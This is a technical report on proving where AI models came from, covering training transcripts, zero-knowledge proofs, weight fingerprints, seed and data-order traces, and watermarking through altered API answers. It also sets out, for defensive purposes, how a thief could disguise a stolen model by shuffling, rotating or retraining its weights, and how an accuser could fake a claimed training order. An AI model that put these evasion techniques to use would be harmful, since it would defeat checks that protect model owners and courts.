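The honest record won all six contests, though one by only 7%. When the judge constructed only 10 or 100 artificial examples for CIFAR-10, a forgery won every time. The margins generally grew with larger networks and harder images, which Chang and colleagues take as a good sign for commercial models. But they didn't test a language model, and constructing artificial text that retraces the training of 70 billion weights would be a much bigger job.

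The method also picks the best of the records submitted, so a forger could win if the real developer never submitted one. With dated checkpoints, a judge might need this test only if both sides had records from the whole winter.

PoLO, the scheme by Deng and colleagues, uses watermarks so that the verifier doesn't have to rerun the training or see private data. The developer divides training into parts and embeds a new watermark in the weights during each one. Each watermark is derived from a hash of the model at the end of the previous part, so a forger who replaces one must redo all the later ones. The verifier only has to read the watermarks, which takes between 1.5% and 10% as much work as rerunning the training.

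Deng and colleagues tested it on two kinds of image classifier and on BERT, an older language model. They detected the marks 99% of the time, and forging the whole chain took 1.1 to 4 times as much computation as honest training. The lower figure is a weak deterrent, since a rival might willingly use 10% more computation than honest training takes to claim somebody else's better model.

PoLO also isn't meant for cases like the employee's. Deng and colleagues assume that models are traded on official marketplaces that refuse any model without a valid mark, and they explicitly exclude internal theft and grey markets. PoLO also changes the model to embed its mark, so a laboratory that chose commitments to leave its model unchanged would lose that advantage.

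### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

In principle, the laboratory could prove that it had carried out every training step correctly without revealing the weights or the data. For each step, the proof would have to cover the model's answers, the calculation of how each weight contributed to its mistakes, and the resulting change to every weight.

*zkDL* (2023) reported proving one training step in under a second for a network with ten million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reported that another system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds per step for an image classifier of about the same size. At Kaizen's rate, proving 18,000 steps, the number in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, would take about six months.

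Later systems have made progress by proving less computation. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves steps of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that this takes 122 to 249 seconds a step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. They report 17 to 31 seconds a step on two to four chips for *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). That system also ties the proof to a committed dataset and a set of rules for using it, so the proof fails if the developer swaps an example, skips an update or changes a setting.

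| System | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One full training step | 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds |
| *VeriLoRA* | One LoRA step | 13 billion weights | About 249 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The score of a finished checkpoint | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the parts measured |

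The largest model with a proved training step therefore has less than a fifth as many weights as the laboratory's, and that step was the easier kind. At 249 seconds per step, proving a thousand LoRA steps would take nearly three days, which is practical for a short fine-tuning run. But if proving the laboratory's 100 days of training took 1,000 times as long as the training itself, the proof would take about 270 years on the same hardware.

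zkLLMPoT avoids this problem by not proving the training at all. The developer commits to a checkpoint, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint predicts it. This shows that the model is as good as the developer says. A thief with the weights could produce the same proof, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading it as a guarantee of where a model came from.

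A more promising approach for large models is to commit to everything during training and prove only what someone later asks about. Xia and colleagues cite a fine-tuning system that commits to intermediate results and later reruns a random sample of them on trusted hardware. The system slows training by 11% to 36%. For a model with 14 billion weights, it stores 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, which would be far too much for a full training run.

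Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have a plan for the largest models. The developer first publishes a hash covering the architecture, the dataset and the starting weights:

h = H(H(architecture) ‖ root of the data ‖ root of the starting weights)

During training, the chips hash selected intermediate results at every step, and the developer publishes the roots. An auditor later picks steps at random. The developer reruns each one and proves in zero knowledge that the results match both the published roots and the rules of training. The proof would check the rounded arithmetic that the chips performed, whereas the systems in the table use a whole-number version of the model.

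The plan also includes a device, controlled by the auditor, that records hashes of the data passing between the machines. Without an independent record, a developer could publish a consistent set of commitments for computations that its cluster never ran. An ordinary timestamp would not prevent this, because it dates the record of a training step without showing that anyone performed the step.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a working prototype is about three years away. They list 13 problems to solve first. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which are both common among the best current systems. For now, a laboratory can publish the hash before training and date its checkpoints, which costs little, and the judge can rerun segments in the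 ordinary way.

### What a sound transcript leaves unproved

Even a perfect transcript doesn't show that the developer had a right to the data. A company could train on pirated books or stolen medical records, and every checkpoint would still follow correctly from the last. But the transcript might help the people whose work the company took. If the company committed to its dataset in advance and a court orders it to open that commitment, an author can check whether the dataset includes a particular book, and the company can't delete the book first without being detected.

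Someone who stole the laboratory's data and code before training began could run the training themselves. They would then have a genuine transcript with accurate dates, so the laboratory would have to prove the theft some other way.

A developer may also have trained the model earlier in secret, which is difficult to rule out. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, raises this problem because the trust would want to know that a developer had used no other data. If the starting weights were already trained on a private dataset, the record of later training can be accurate but still misleading about the model.

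Generating the starting weights from a seed solves this for a model trained from scratch. But many companies start from an existing model, so they also need that model's transcript. If its developer never kept one, the evidence goes back only to the day the company downloaded the model.

A seed also can't show where the data came from. Suppose the rival in case (c) builds its dataset from answers it collected from the laboratory's model. If it starts from properly seeded weights, commits to the dataset in advance and dates every checkpoint, its transcript would pass every test described here.

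## Fine-tuned copies of a committed model

A good training transcript shows where the laboratory's model came from, but it doesn't connect that model to the rival's. In case (b), the rival took the laboratory's file and trained it further on legal documents, so the two files have different digests. The laboratory needs another way to show that the models are related, and then that the rival was the one who copied.

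### What is left of the hashes

Changing one weight changes the hash of its block and all 18 hashes above it, including the root, R. Fine-tuning can change billions of weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) therefore rules out cryptographic hashes for tracing a model's ancestry.

Blocks that fine-tuning doesn't change still match, and developers often train only part of a model to save computation. If the laboratory's model has 80 layers and the rival trained only the last ten, about seven-eighths of the blocks, or nearly 117,000, would still match. If the rival used LoRA and kept the added weights in a separate file, all the original blocks would match. Even one match is strong evidence of copying, unless the block came from a public model or contains only standard values.

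If the rival trained every layer, probably no 1 MiB block will match, even if most of the weights stay the same. Near 0.15625, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.001 apart, so rounding removes any change smaller than half that when the rival saves the file. If only one weight in a thousand still differs after rounding, the chance that a 1 MiB block of 524,288 weights is unchanged is 0.999^524,288, or about 10^−228. With 1 KiB blocks of 512 weights, about 60% would still match, which is a good reason to choose small blocks.

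A thief can easily destroy these matches too. Converting the file to a less precise number format changes some of the weights in most blocks. The thief can also reorder the units inside each layer, or rescale them. For example, suppose a unit multiplies its input by 0.2 and passes the result on with a weight of 0.5. If the thief doubles the first weight to 0.4 and halves the second to 0.25, the unit has the same effect, since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4 × 0.25. The model gives the same answers, but every block that contains these weights has a new hash. Rescaling is exact only for some types of unit.

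### A fixed reference for comparison

The judge can still use the commitment to establish a fixed reference. The laboratory opens the commitment to a trusted examiner or inside attested hardware, and the examiner confirms that the weights match C. A statistical test then checks whether the rival's weights resemble the committed weights more closely than chance would explain.

Without a fixed reference, a dishonest accuser could download a rival's public model, train it for an hour and present the result as the "original". Any good test would correctly find the two models related. The commitment must therefore be older than the rival's model.

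### Testing whether two models are independent

Zhu and colleagues begin with a null hypothesis, an assumption that the test tries to reject. Theirs is that the two models are independent:

H_0: θ_1 ⊥ θ_2,

where θ_1 and θ_2 are the two sets of weights. They treat only the starting weights as random. Two models that began from separate random weights therefore count as independent, even if their developers used the same data.

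Zhu and colleagues found a way for the judge to see how similar independent models would look. It takes very little computation and gives comparisons as good as those from training thousands of models, which would be far too expensive. When training begins, the units in a layer are interchangeable, because the program draws random weights for each of them in the same way. The usual training methods also treat all units alike, so if the units had started in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. The judge can therefore shuffle the units of the accuser's finished model, and each shuffled copy is a model that training was just as likely to produce.

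If the suspect's model is independent, it has no reason to resemble the original more than the shuffled copies. The judge makes T copies and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar to the suspect's model as the original is) / (T + 1).

This is a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much similarity if the null hypothesis is true. With 99 copies, the lowest possible value is 0.01. Reaching a p-value of one in a billion this way would take about a billion copies.

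A shortcut avoids this. For each layer, the judge pairs every unit in one model with a unit in the other, choosing the pairs that are most similar overall. If the suspect fine-tuned the accuser's model, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random shuffle. The judge measures how orderly it is with Spearman's rank correlation,

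r = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and d is the difference between the two positions in each pair. Suppose a layer has four units, and they pair as 1–1, 2–2, 3–4 and 4–3. The squared differences add up to 2, so r = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. With only four units this could easily be luck, but a layer in a typical seven-billion-parameter model has 11,008 units, and luck would almost never put them even roughly in order. The judge converts r into a p-value for each layer and combines the layers into a single result.

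Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. The test identified all 69 pairs of related models. Its p-values for these pairs were typically below about 10^−307, too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had undergone further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as its ancestor, Llama 2, was originally trained on.

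Comparing the models' answers worked much worse. CodeLlama is a fine-tuned copy of Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the predictions of two independently trained models did.

These p-values are exact, so if two models are independent, a p-value below 0.01 comes up 1% of the time, whatever data the developers used. An honest rival has this protection however it trained its model. But the guarantee assumes that the accuser's model came straight out of ordinary training, which a dishonest accuser could exploit. The accuser could take an unrelated model, pair its units with those of the rival's model, and reorder its units to line up with their pairs. The accuser's model would give the same answers as before, but the pairing would now be in perfect order, so the p-value would be tiny.

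A commitment prevents this trick if it is older than the rival's model, because the accuser can't arrange units to suit weights that don't exist yet. A judge should therefore test the weights exactly as the accuser committed them, with the units in their original order.

### A test for disguised copies

A thief can defeat the exact test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. The pairs are still just as similar, but their order is random, so r is close to zero. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this situation.

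The test uses a feature of most current language models. In each layer, two tables of weights, called "gate" and "up", each produce one number per unit, and the model multiplies the two numbers together. Anyone who reorders the units in one table has to reorder the other the same way, or the model stops working. So the judge runs both models on the same text and pairs up their units twice, once by their gate numbers and once by their up numbers. If the models are related, the two pairings agree, even if the thief has shuffled the units. If the models are independent, both pairings are arbitrary, so there is no reason for them to agree.

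Zhu and colleagues compared both tests with HuRef, an earlier fingerprint that multiplies certain tables of weights together and scores how similar the products are. To disguise a model, they rotated its internal coordinates and adjusted the other weights to compensate, which leaves its answers unchanged. The table shows how models compare with Llama 2-7B:

| Model compared with Llama 2-7B | HuRef score | Exact test | Test for disguised copies |
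|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, a fine-tuned copy | 1.00 | Below 10^−307 | Below 10^−307 |
| Vicuna, disguised | 0.16 | 0.69 | Below 10^−307 |
| Llama 2-7B itself, disguised | 0.08 | 0.52 | Below 10^−307 |
| The first LLaMA-7B, independent | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| AmberChat, independent | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

The disguise made Llama 2 look unrelated to itself on the first two measures, but it had no effect on the third.

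The results of the second test are not exact p-values, because nobody has proved how often it gives a low number for independent models. On the 141 independent pairs, its results were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as exact p-values would be. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data with different starting weights and data order, and the test gave no false positive. A court could reasonably accept these results as support for the test when it gives 10^−300, but the missing proof would matter if it gave 0.001.

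They also tried harder to disguise Vicuna by replacing one of its layers with a new one, twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the old one. They repeated this for each of the 32 layers, one at a time. Even when they tested only the replaced layer, the result was never above 10^−26. They didn't replace all the layers at once, which a thief with enough computing power might try.

The second test can also compare models of different sizes and locate the parts they share. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B. The test matched each of the small model's 28 layers to a layer of the large one, and showed that Meta had left out layers 11, 17, 23 and 29. If the rival had built only part of its model from the laboratory's, a judge could use the test to find that part.

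### Newer fingerprints and how to attack them

*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, a survey from May 2026, divides fingerprints by whether they compare models' weights, inner activity, or answers. According to the survey, comparing weights gives strong evidence but generally requires full access to them. Several methods from 2026 are designed to make such evidence harder to disguise.

Thakur and Khoury's method removes the effect of reordering and rescaling by algebra. In each layer, one table of weights, W_in, leads into the units and another, W_out, leads out of them. If a thief reorders or rescales the units, W_in becomes P W_in and W_out becomes W_out P^−1, where P describes the change. But the product of the two tables is the same as before:

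(W_out P^−1)(P W_in) = W_out W_in.

This is the calculation in which 0.2 × 0.5 and 0.4 × 0.25 both give 0.1, done for all the units together. Products from unrelated models also share a pattern along the diagonal, so Thakur and Khoury subtract it and compare what remains. Their score is the average cosine similarity over all layers.

Two fine-tuned copies of Llama 2-7B scored 0.995 and 0.996 when compared with the original. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. None of seven independent models with the same architecture scored above 0.0004. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the units of fine-tuned copies, their score changed by less than one ten-millionth, while the similarity measured by directly comparing weights fell by over 93%.

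The gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 is convincing, but the formal guarantee is weak. If a suspect's model scores higher than n unrelated models, the p-value is at most 1/(n + 1). With seven models, that limit is one in eight. A judge would have to find or train many more unrelated models to get a guarantee like the one from Zhu and colleagues' exact test.

One way to attack the score is to train the stolen copy specifically to lower it. On a small test network, Thakur and Khoury brought a copy's score down to the level of unrelated models with a 1.5% loss in performance, and reliably below that level with a 12% loss. A thief might readily accept the 1.5% loss. It isn't clear whether a large language model would be as easy to disguise.

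The other attack is to rotate the model's internal coordinates. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that this would destroy their score, but they argue that it would also break models like Llama, because these contain learned scaling factors. That seems wrong. Zhu and colleagues' disguise moves the scaling factors into the neighbouring weights before rotating, and they proved that the model's answers stay the same. The disguise should therefore also defeat Thakur and Khoury's score, although they didn't test it. Reversing the rotation is unreliable, since Zhu and colleagues found that the obvious method also makes unrelated models line up. For now, Zhu and colleagues' test for disguised copies looks like the safer choice.

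*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares singular values, numbers that summarise how strongly a table of weights stretches its inputs in different directions. Reordering the units doesn't change these values, but rescaling the weights can. A simpler comparison of singular values failed completely when Thakur and Khoury rescaled the weights, so a judge should want to see the new method pass the same test.

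Other methods run the models and examine their internal activity. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AttnDiff*, give both models 60 pairs of prompts, with a small edit separating the prompts in each pair, and compare how each model's attention shifts. Related models scored above 0.98 and unrelated families below 0.22. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the activity behind a model's refusals of harmful requests. It correctly identified most of 76 derivatives, but it is vulnerable to training that removes the refusals, which some people already do for other reasons.

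A thief can also hide a copy inside a bigger model. *FNF* (2026) calls this "weight repackaging", in which a developer takes an open model, adds layers or widens existing ones, and trains it further. Thakur and Khoury's score requires two models of the same shape, so it can't detect such copies. The *FNF* method compares which units are active together and can match models of different sizes.

### Traces of the starting weights

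All of these methods compare two finished models. A November 2026 study suggests that a judge could also compare a finished model with the random numbers it started from.

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* was about chips rather than theft. The investigators recovered traces of the starting weights from published models, then searched for the seed and type of chip that would reproduce them. They concluded that six recent models from four Chinese companies had started on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which the companies need a US licence to import. The method's results matched the disclosed hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

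Traces of the starting weights survive months of training because training adds changes to those weights without erasing them. Even a faint trace is detectable across millions of weights. The correlation between n weights and an unrelated set of random numbers is typically about 1/√n. For an 8,192-by-8,192 table, that is 1/8,192, or 0.00012. A correlation of 0.01 would be 82 times larger, or "82 sigma", where one sigma is the typical size of a chance result.

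Unemployment Labs tried about six trillion combinations of seed and layout, so some were bound to match fairly well by luck. They estimated that the best match from luck alone would reach about 8 sigma. The strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma.

The investigators found that two of Moonshot AI's models, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro, began from the same seed, so they think K3.1-Pro may be K3 with more training. Nothing is improper about this because both models belong to the same company, but the same evidence could reveal a stolen model.

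### A seed as evidence

Suppose the laboratory commits to its seed on 20 November, the day before training starts. In September, it opens the commitment, and the judge generates the starting weights from the seed and measures how well they correlate with the rival's model. The judge tries only one seed, so the calculation doesn't have to allow for a lucky match among trillions of seeds. The probability of getting an 8-sigma result by chance would be less than one in a quadrillion.

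This would also be better evidence than a resemblance between two finished models, because it indicates who copied whom. If the rival's model started from random numbers that the laboratory had fixed in November, then it came from the laboratory's training run or someone's copy of it.

A committed seed is evidence of a model's origin only if nobody else would have used the same seed. Programmers often choose seeds like 0 or 42, so two honest developers with the same software, architecture and chips could get identical starting weights. A dishonest accuser could also commit to a few popular seeds and wait for someone to use one. The judge should therefore accept only long, random seeds, or seeds computed from the training data, as Choi and colleagues propose.

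A long seed also stops a thief from working out its value. Searching six trillion combinations is feasible, but a random 64-bit seed has three million times as many possible values. Even if the thief recovered the seed from the stolen weights, any commitment the thief made to it would be dated after the theft.

The laboratory should commit to the starting weights as well as the seed, since the same seed can produce different starting weights on different chips. If a rival has disguised a stolen copy by reordering its units or rotating its weights, the judge would first have to undo those changes, perhaps by matching the copy's units to those of the laboratory's finished model.

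Starting weights also affect how a model behaves, which may make them harder to hide. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random text to untrained models and found that they predicted certain tokens much more often than others. One model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens predicted the same token 6.35% of the time. With a different seed, the same model predicted another token most often, 10.2% of the time.

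Li and colleagues trained small models from four different seeds on the same data in the same order. They gave random inputs to the trained and untrained versions, picked out the parts of the last layer that both versions favoured, and tested whether these rose and fell together. Each trained model matched its own starting point, with p-values from about 10^−9 to 0.003. In four comparisons with the wrong starting point, the lowest p-value was 0.035, above their cut-off of 0.01.

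A judge would make this comparison with a committed seed, and no other fingerprint tested could do it. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SeedPrints*, a related paper from the same group, that tests on fine-tuned models are much easier and may give a false sense of safety. A p-value of 0.003 is too weak to decide a lawsuit, especially if the laboratory has tested 20 suspects. The trace also fades with further training. The method gave only 0.002 between Llama 2 and CodeLlama, which was trained on another 500 billion tokens. Comparing the weights directly looks far more powerful when the judge has the rival's file.

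### Suspects that only answer questions

If the judge has no access to the rival's weights, the laboratory can use another trace of its training run, the order of the data. Kuditipudi and colleagues observe that a language model memorizes passages from late in its training slightly better than earlier ones. A fine-tuned copy inherits this difference, so it should predict the later passages slightly better.

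To test a suspect's model, the accuser does the following:

1. Choose a random sample of passages from the training data, and note the position t of each in the training order.
2. Ask the suspect's model for the probability of each passage.
3. Divide each probability by the one that an unrelated reference model gives, and take the logarithm. This allows for the fact that some passages are simply easier to predict.
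4. Calculate the rank correlation between these numbers and the positions.

If the accuser shuffled the data at random and the suspect's model is independent of the accuser's, the correlation should be close to zero, and its p-value is exact.

Even for a model tested on its own training data, the correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With 100,000 passages, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.003, so a real correlation of 0.02 would be more than six times larger, with a p-value of around 10^−10. With 1,000 passages, the same correlation would be indistinguishable from chance.

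Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned copies of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose training order is public. For 25 of the 29 Pythia copies, the p-value was 10^−8 or lower. For all 12 OLMo copies, it was below 10^−4.

The four exceptions among the Pythia copies were all of the smallest size tested, 1.4 billion weights. Three of them had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, giving the average token less than a quarter of the probability that the original model gave it. A thief could hide a theft this way, but the model would lose most of its usefulness.

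Further training on good data didn't hide the trace. One version of OLMo was trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the data in question, and the test still gave a p-value below 10^−4, although it needed 256 million tokens of queries.

The test also suggested that the developers had mislabelled a model called pythia-2.8b-deduped. The model didn't fit its stated data order at all, but it fitted the order for a different version of the dataset with a p-value of about 10^−60.

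Simply comparing two models' answers is less reliable. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two independently trained Pythia models gave the same output 80% of the time, while one of those models and its fine-tuned copy agreed only 77% of the time. Anyone using this agreement as a test would have accused an innocent developer, with an apparent p-value of about 1 in 100,000.

### What the queries cost

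Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a test with 64 million tokens, which is usually enough for a p-value below 0.001, would cost about $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. The cost is trivial, but their procedure involves 56 million short requests. Sending 100 requests a second would take six and a half days, and the rival might notice and block the account.

Many services return only text, not probabilities. The accuser can then give the model the beginning of a passage and check whether it continues with the right token. One reply is a very rough guide to that token's probability, but the test still gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an unmodified OLMo model across three million passages.

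The reference model may be a bigger problem for a private laboratory. Kuditipudi and colleagues could use a near twin, trained on almost the same data in a different order. In one test with 20 million tokens, this gave a p-value of 8 × 10^−20. The p-value rose to 0.008 with Meta's Llama 3 as the reference, and to 0.21 with no reference. A laboratory that hasn't trained a twin would have to use a less suitable reference and make many more queries. An older model of its own, trained on similar data, might be a good compromise.

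The laboratory also has to send parts of its private training data to the rival's servers and show the judge what it sent. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest using only data that the laboratory is willing to disclose, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. If the laboratory has committed to its data with a Merkle tree, it can open those articles and their positions and keep the rest secret.

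The test is much harder when the accuser has only some text that the suspect's model wrote. One version looks for phrases that the text shares with the training data, and it needs several hundred thousand tokens even if the suspect hasn't changed the model. Another version repeats the end of the accuser's training run several times, shuffling the data each time, then checks whether the text fits the original model unusually well. For a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a typical p-value of 0.0014. But in experiments with tiny models, this version stopped working once the suspect had fine-tuned on about 1% as much data as the original training used. Repeating even 1% of a $100 million run would also cost $1 million each time.

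### Why the order needs a date

The p-value in the query test is valid only if the training order is independent of the suspect's model. Kuditipudi and colleagues assume that the accuser shuffled the data and reports the order truthfully. In a dispute, the judge has no reason to assume either.

An accuser who can choose the claimed training order after seeing the rival's model can fake any result. They could use the model to compute the probabilities of 100,000 passages, sort the passages from least to most likely, and claim to have trained on them in that order. The correlation between order and probability would be 1. Since real correlations are tiny, a careful cheat would partly shuffle the list to lower the correlation to a believable 0.05, which would still give a p-value of about 10^−56.

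A dated commitment to the data and its order prevents this. If the laboratory committed to the order on 20 November and the rival's model appeared the following September, the laboratory can't have chosen the order to fit that model.

But the date alone doesn't show that the order was random. A dishonest accuser could commit in advance to an order from difficult passages to easy ones. Every competent model predicts the later passages better, so every model would seem to be a copy. The reference model corrects for some of this, but perhaps not all. Liu and colleagues exploited the same weakness with their altered pictures.

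The remedy is to set the order with a hash. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the order follows from a seed computed from the data and a 32-bit number that the developer may pick. A dishonest developer could try all 4.3 billion values of that number and keep the order that best fits some typical model. A judge could correct for this by multiplying the p-value by 4.3 billion. A p-value of 10^−60 would still be overwhelming evidence after the correction, but one of 10^−8 would be worthless. It would be simpler to replace the developer's number with a public random value that appears after the developer has committed to the data.

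### Which model came first

Similarity between two sets of weights is symmetric. Thakur and Khoury's score for A and B equals the score for B and A, and they say that finding which model came from the other requires other records. Zhu and colleagues can't tell whether one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other or both have a common ancestor. So when a test shows that the laboratory's and the rival's models are related, the rival may have copied the laboratory, the laboratory may have copied the rival, or both may have started from a third model.

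A dated commitment makes the second explanation less likely. If the laboratory's weights existed on 2 March and the rival can't show anything from before September, the rival would have to argue that it had the model first but kept no evidence, and that the laboratory then obtained it. This is possible, particularly if the rival is a small company that didn't know about timestamping. The date doesn't help rule out a third model.

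Traces of the training run can do more, because they don't work equally in both directions. Suppose the laboratory had secretly taken the rival's model and trained it further. The laboratory's model would remember the order of the laboratory's data, but the rival's model would not, because it never saw that data in that order. If the rival's model does show traces of an order that the laboratory fixed in advance, it must have come from the laboratory's run. The same goes for the seed:

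| Evidence | The rival copied the laboratory | The laboratory copied the rival | Both copied a third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sets of weights are related | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| The laboratory has the earliest date | Expected | Possible if the rival kept no records | Possible |
| The rival's model has traces of the laboratory's committed seed | Expected if the laboratory trained from scratch | Not expected | Not expected |
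| The rival's model has traces of the laboratory's own data order | Expected | Not expected | Not expected |

If the laboratory began with a public model, the starting weights and the early data order came from that model's developer, and every other model descended from it will have traces of them too. The laboratory would have to rely only on the order of the data it added itself, and a short fine-tuning run offers far fewer passages to test.

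A fine-tuned copy can still have an earlier timestamp than the original if someone steals the weights before the laboratory registers them. The employee who copied the finished weights on the evening of 1 March could fine-tune them overnight and register the result first. The laboratory's commitment to a seed and data order, dated 20 November, would expose this, because the employee's model would contain traces of both.

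The data order might also show when a checkpoint was stolen. If a rival took a checkpoint in mid-February and continued training it on other data, its model should have traces of the laboratory's order up to that day and none afterwards. The judge could run the test separately on the passages from each week and see where the traces stop. Kuditipudi and colleagues didn't try this, and the traces from a single week may be too faint to detect. If it worked, the laboratory could check its access logs to see who had been able to copy the checkpoint that week.

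## Models trained on a committed model's outputs

In case (c), the rival never had the laboratory's weights and trained its own network on answers from the laboratory's model. An independence test should correctly find no link between the two models' weights, and the rival's model also has no trace of the laboratory's seed or data order.

A student and its teacher may not have parts that a judge could compare. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) trained 24 kinds of student on one teacher's answers. The teacher had 14 billion weights and the smallest student had 135 million. All the students started from public models, such as versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, so a test of their weights would link them to those models and not to the teacher.

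The laboratory therefore needs other evidence, either records of who collected its answers or signs of those answers in the rival's model.

### The accusations of 2026

The main public dispute about distillation is based on records of access. In their advisory of 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies used resellers that hide a customer's identity, grey-market proxy services known as "transfer stations", and premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers. They also say that software automatically switched routes when a provider blocked one.

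This is evidence about accounts and traffic. The agencies also name the models each company allegedly used, such as Claude Fable 5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, but cite no tests of K3 or of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 in support. They may have intelligence they can't publish. Without it, outsiders can't check whether a company that collected the answers also trained a particular model on them.

Some of the dates also seem inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek collected data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating both models, which may account for part of the mismatch, but a judge would want it explained.

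Anthropic had made similar accusations in February. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three companies had replied when the article appeared. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

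China's Foreign Ministry rejected the September accusations and attributed the country's progress to its own science and technology, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Можно ли украсть нейросеть через её ответы?*, an article on a Russian security news site. Antipov adds that the advisory is the agencies' position, not a court finding.

Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, had already answered the claim about K3 in July, after the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made it. Xia replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distill, train and release a leading model in 15 days, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence.

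If Moonshot had no earlier access to Fable, Xia's reply is a good argument that K3 wasn't built from Fable's answers. It is a weaker argument against a short final stage of training on them, since 1,900 answers were enough for each of Chang and Elsahar's students, although these were much smaller models. If Moonshot had published a commitment to K3's weights on 30 June, an examiner could now test that version and the released one for signs of Fable's answers. The June version couldn't contain any, so a clear difference between the two would be strong evidence against Moonshot, and no clear difference would support its account.

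### Wrong answers as a mark

The agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which makes the answers less useful as training data. *DAWN*, from 2019, describes another use for altered answers. The provider gives every customer a few wrong ones, and anyone who trains a copy on the answers trains the mark into it. For an image classifier behind an API, the system works as follows:

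1. A customer sends a picture. DAWN hashes it with a secret key, which gives 256 bits.
2. DAWN reads the first 128 bits as a number. If the number is in, say, the lowest 0.1% of possible values, the customer gets a wrong answer.
3. The other 128 bits determine how DAWN shuffles the probabilities of the classes to produce the wrong answer. The same picture always gets the same answer, whoever sends it.
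4. DAWN records the picture and the wrong answer under the customer's account. All such pairs form that customer's trigger set.
5. The owner publishes a hash of the model on a dated public board, and later a hash of each customer's trigger set.
6. In a dispute, the judge sends the trigger set to the suspect's service and counts how many of the wrong answers come back.

The judge accepts a trigger set only if its hash was posted after the hash of the owner's model. The set can prove copying only if the suspect's model has no posted hash or one posted after the owner's. A suspect can contest the claim only by producing a model whose hash is already on the board, and the judge treats the model with the earlier hash as the original.

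These rules don't require the trigger set to be older than the suspect's model. An owner with an old hash could therefore find pictures on which its model and an innocent rival's disagree, then register the rival's answers as a trigger set. Adi and colleagues' early commitments prevent this. A judge should accept only trigger sets registered before the suspect's model appeared, and could also check that the wrong answers follow from a key the owner committed to at the start.

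DAWN's designers wanted the chance of a false match to be below 2^−64, even if the judge tried the trigger sets of a million customers. By their calculation, this required between 27 and 109 wrong answers, depending on the number of classes. They then copied six classifiers, using two published methods of extracting a model through its API:

| Classifier | Answers altered | Copy's accuracy without DAWN | Copy's accuracy with DAWN | Wrong answers the copy repeated |
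|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.426% | 95.0% | 78.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, small network | 0.184% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.068% | 60.0% | 61.0% | 71.2% |
| Traffic signs, large network | 0.047% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 0.109% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 100% |
| 256 kinds of object | 0.027% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 93.5% |

The pass mark was 50%, so the judge would have caught all six copies. Honest customers lost very little accuracy. For the large CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, it fell from 94.7% to 94.6%.

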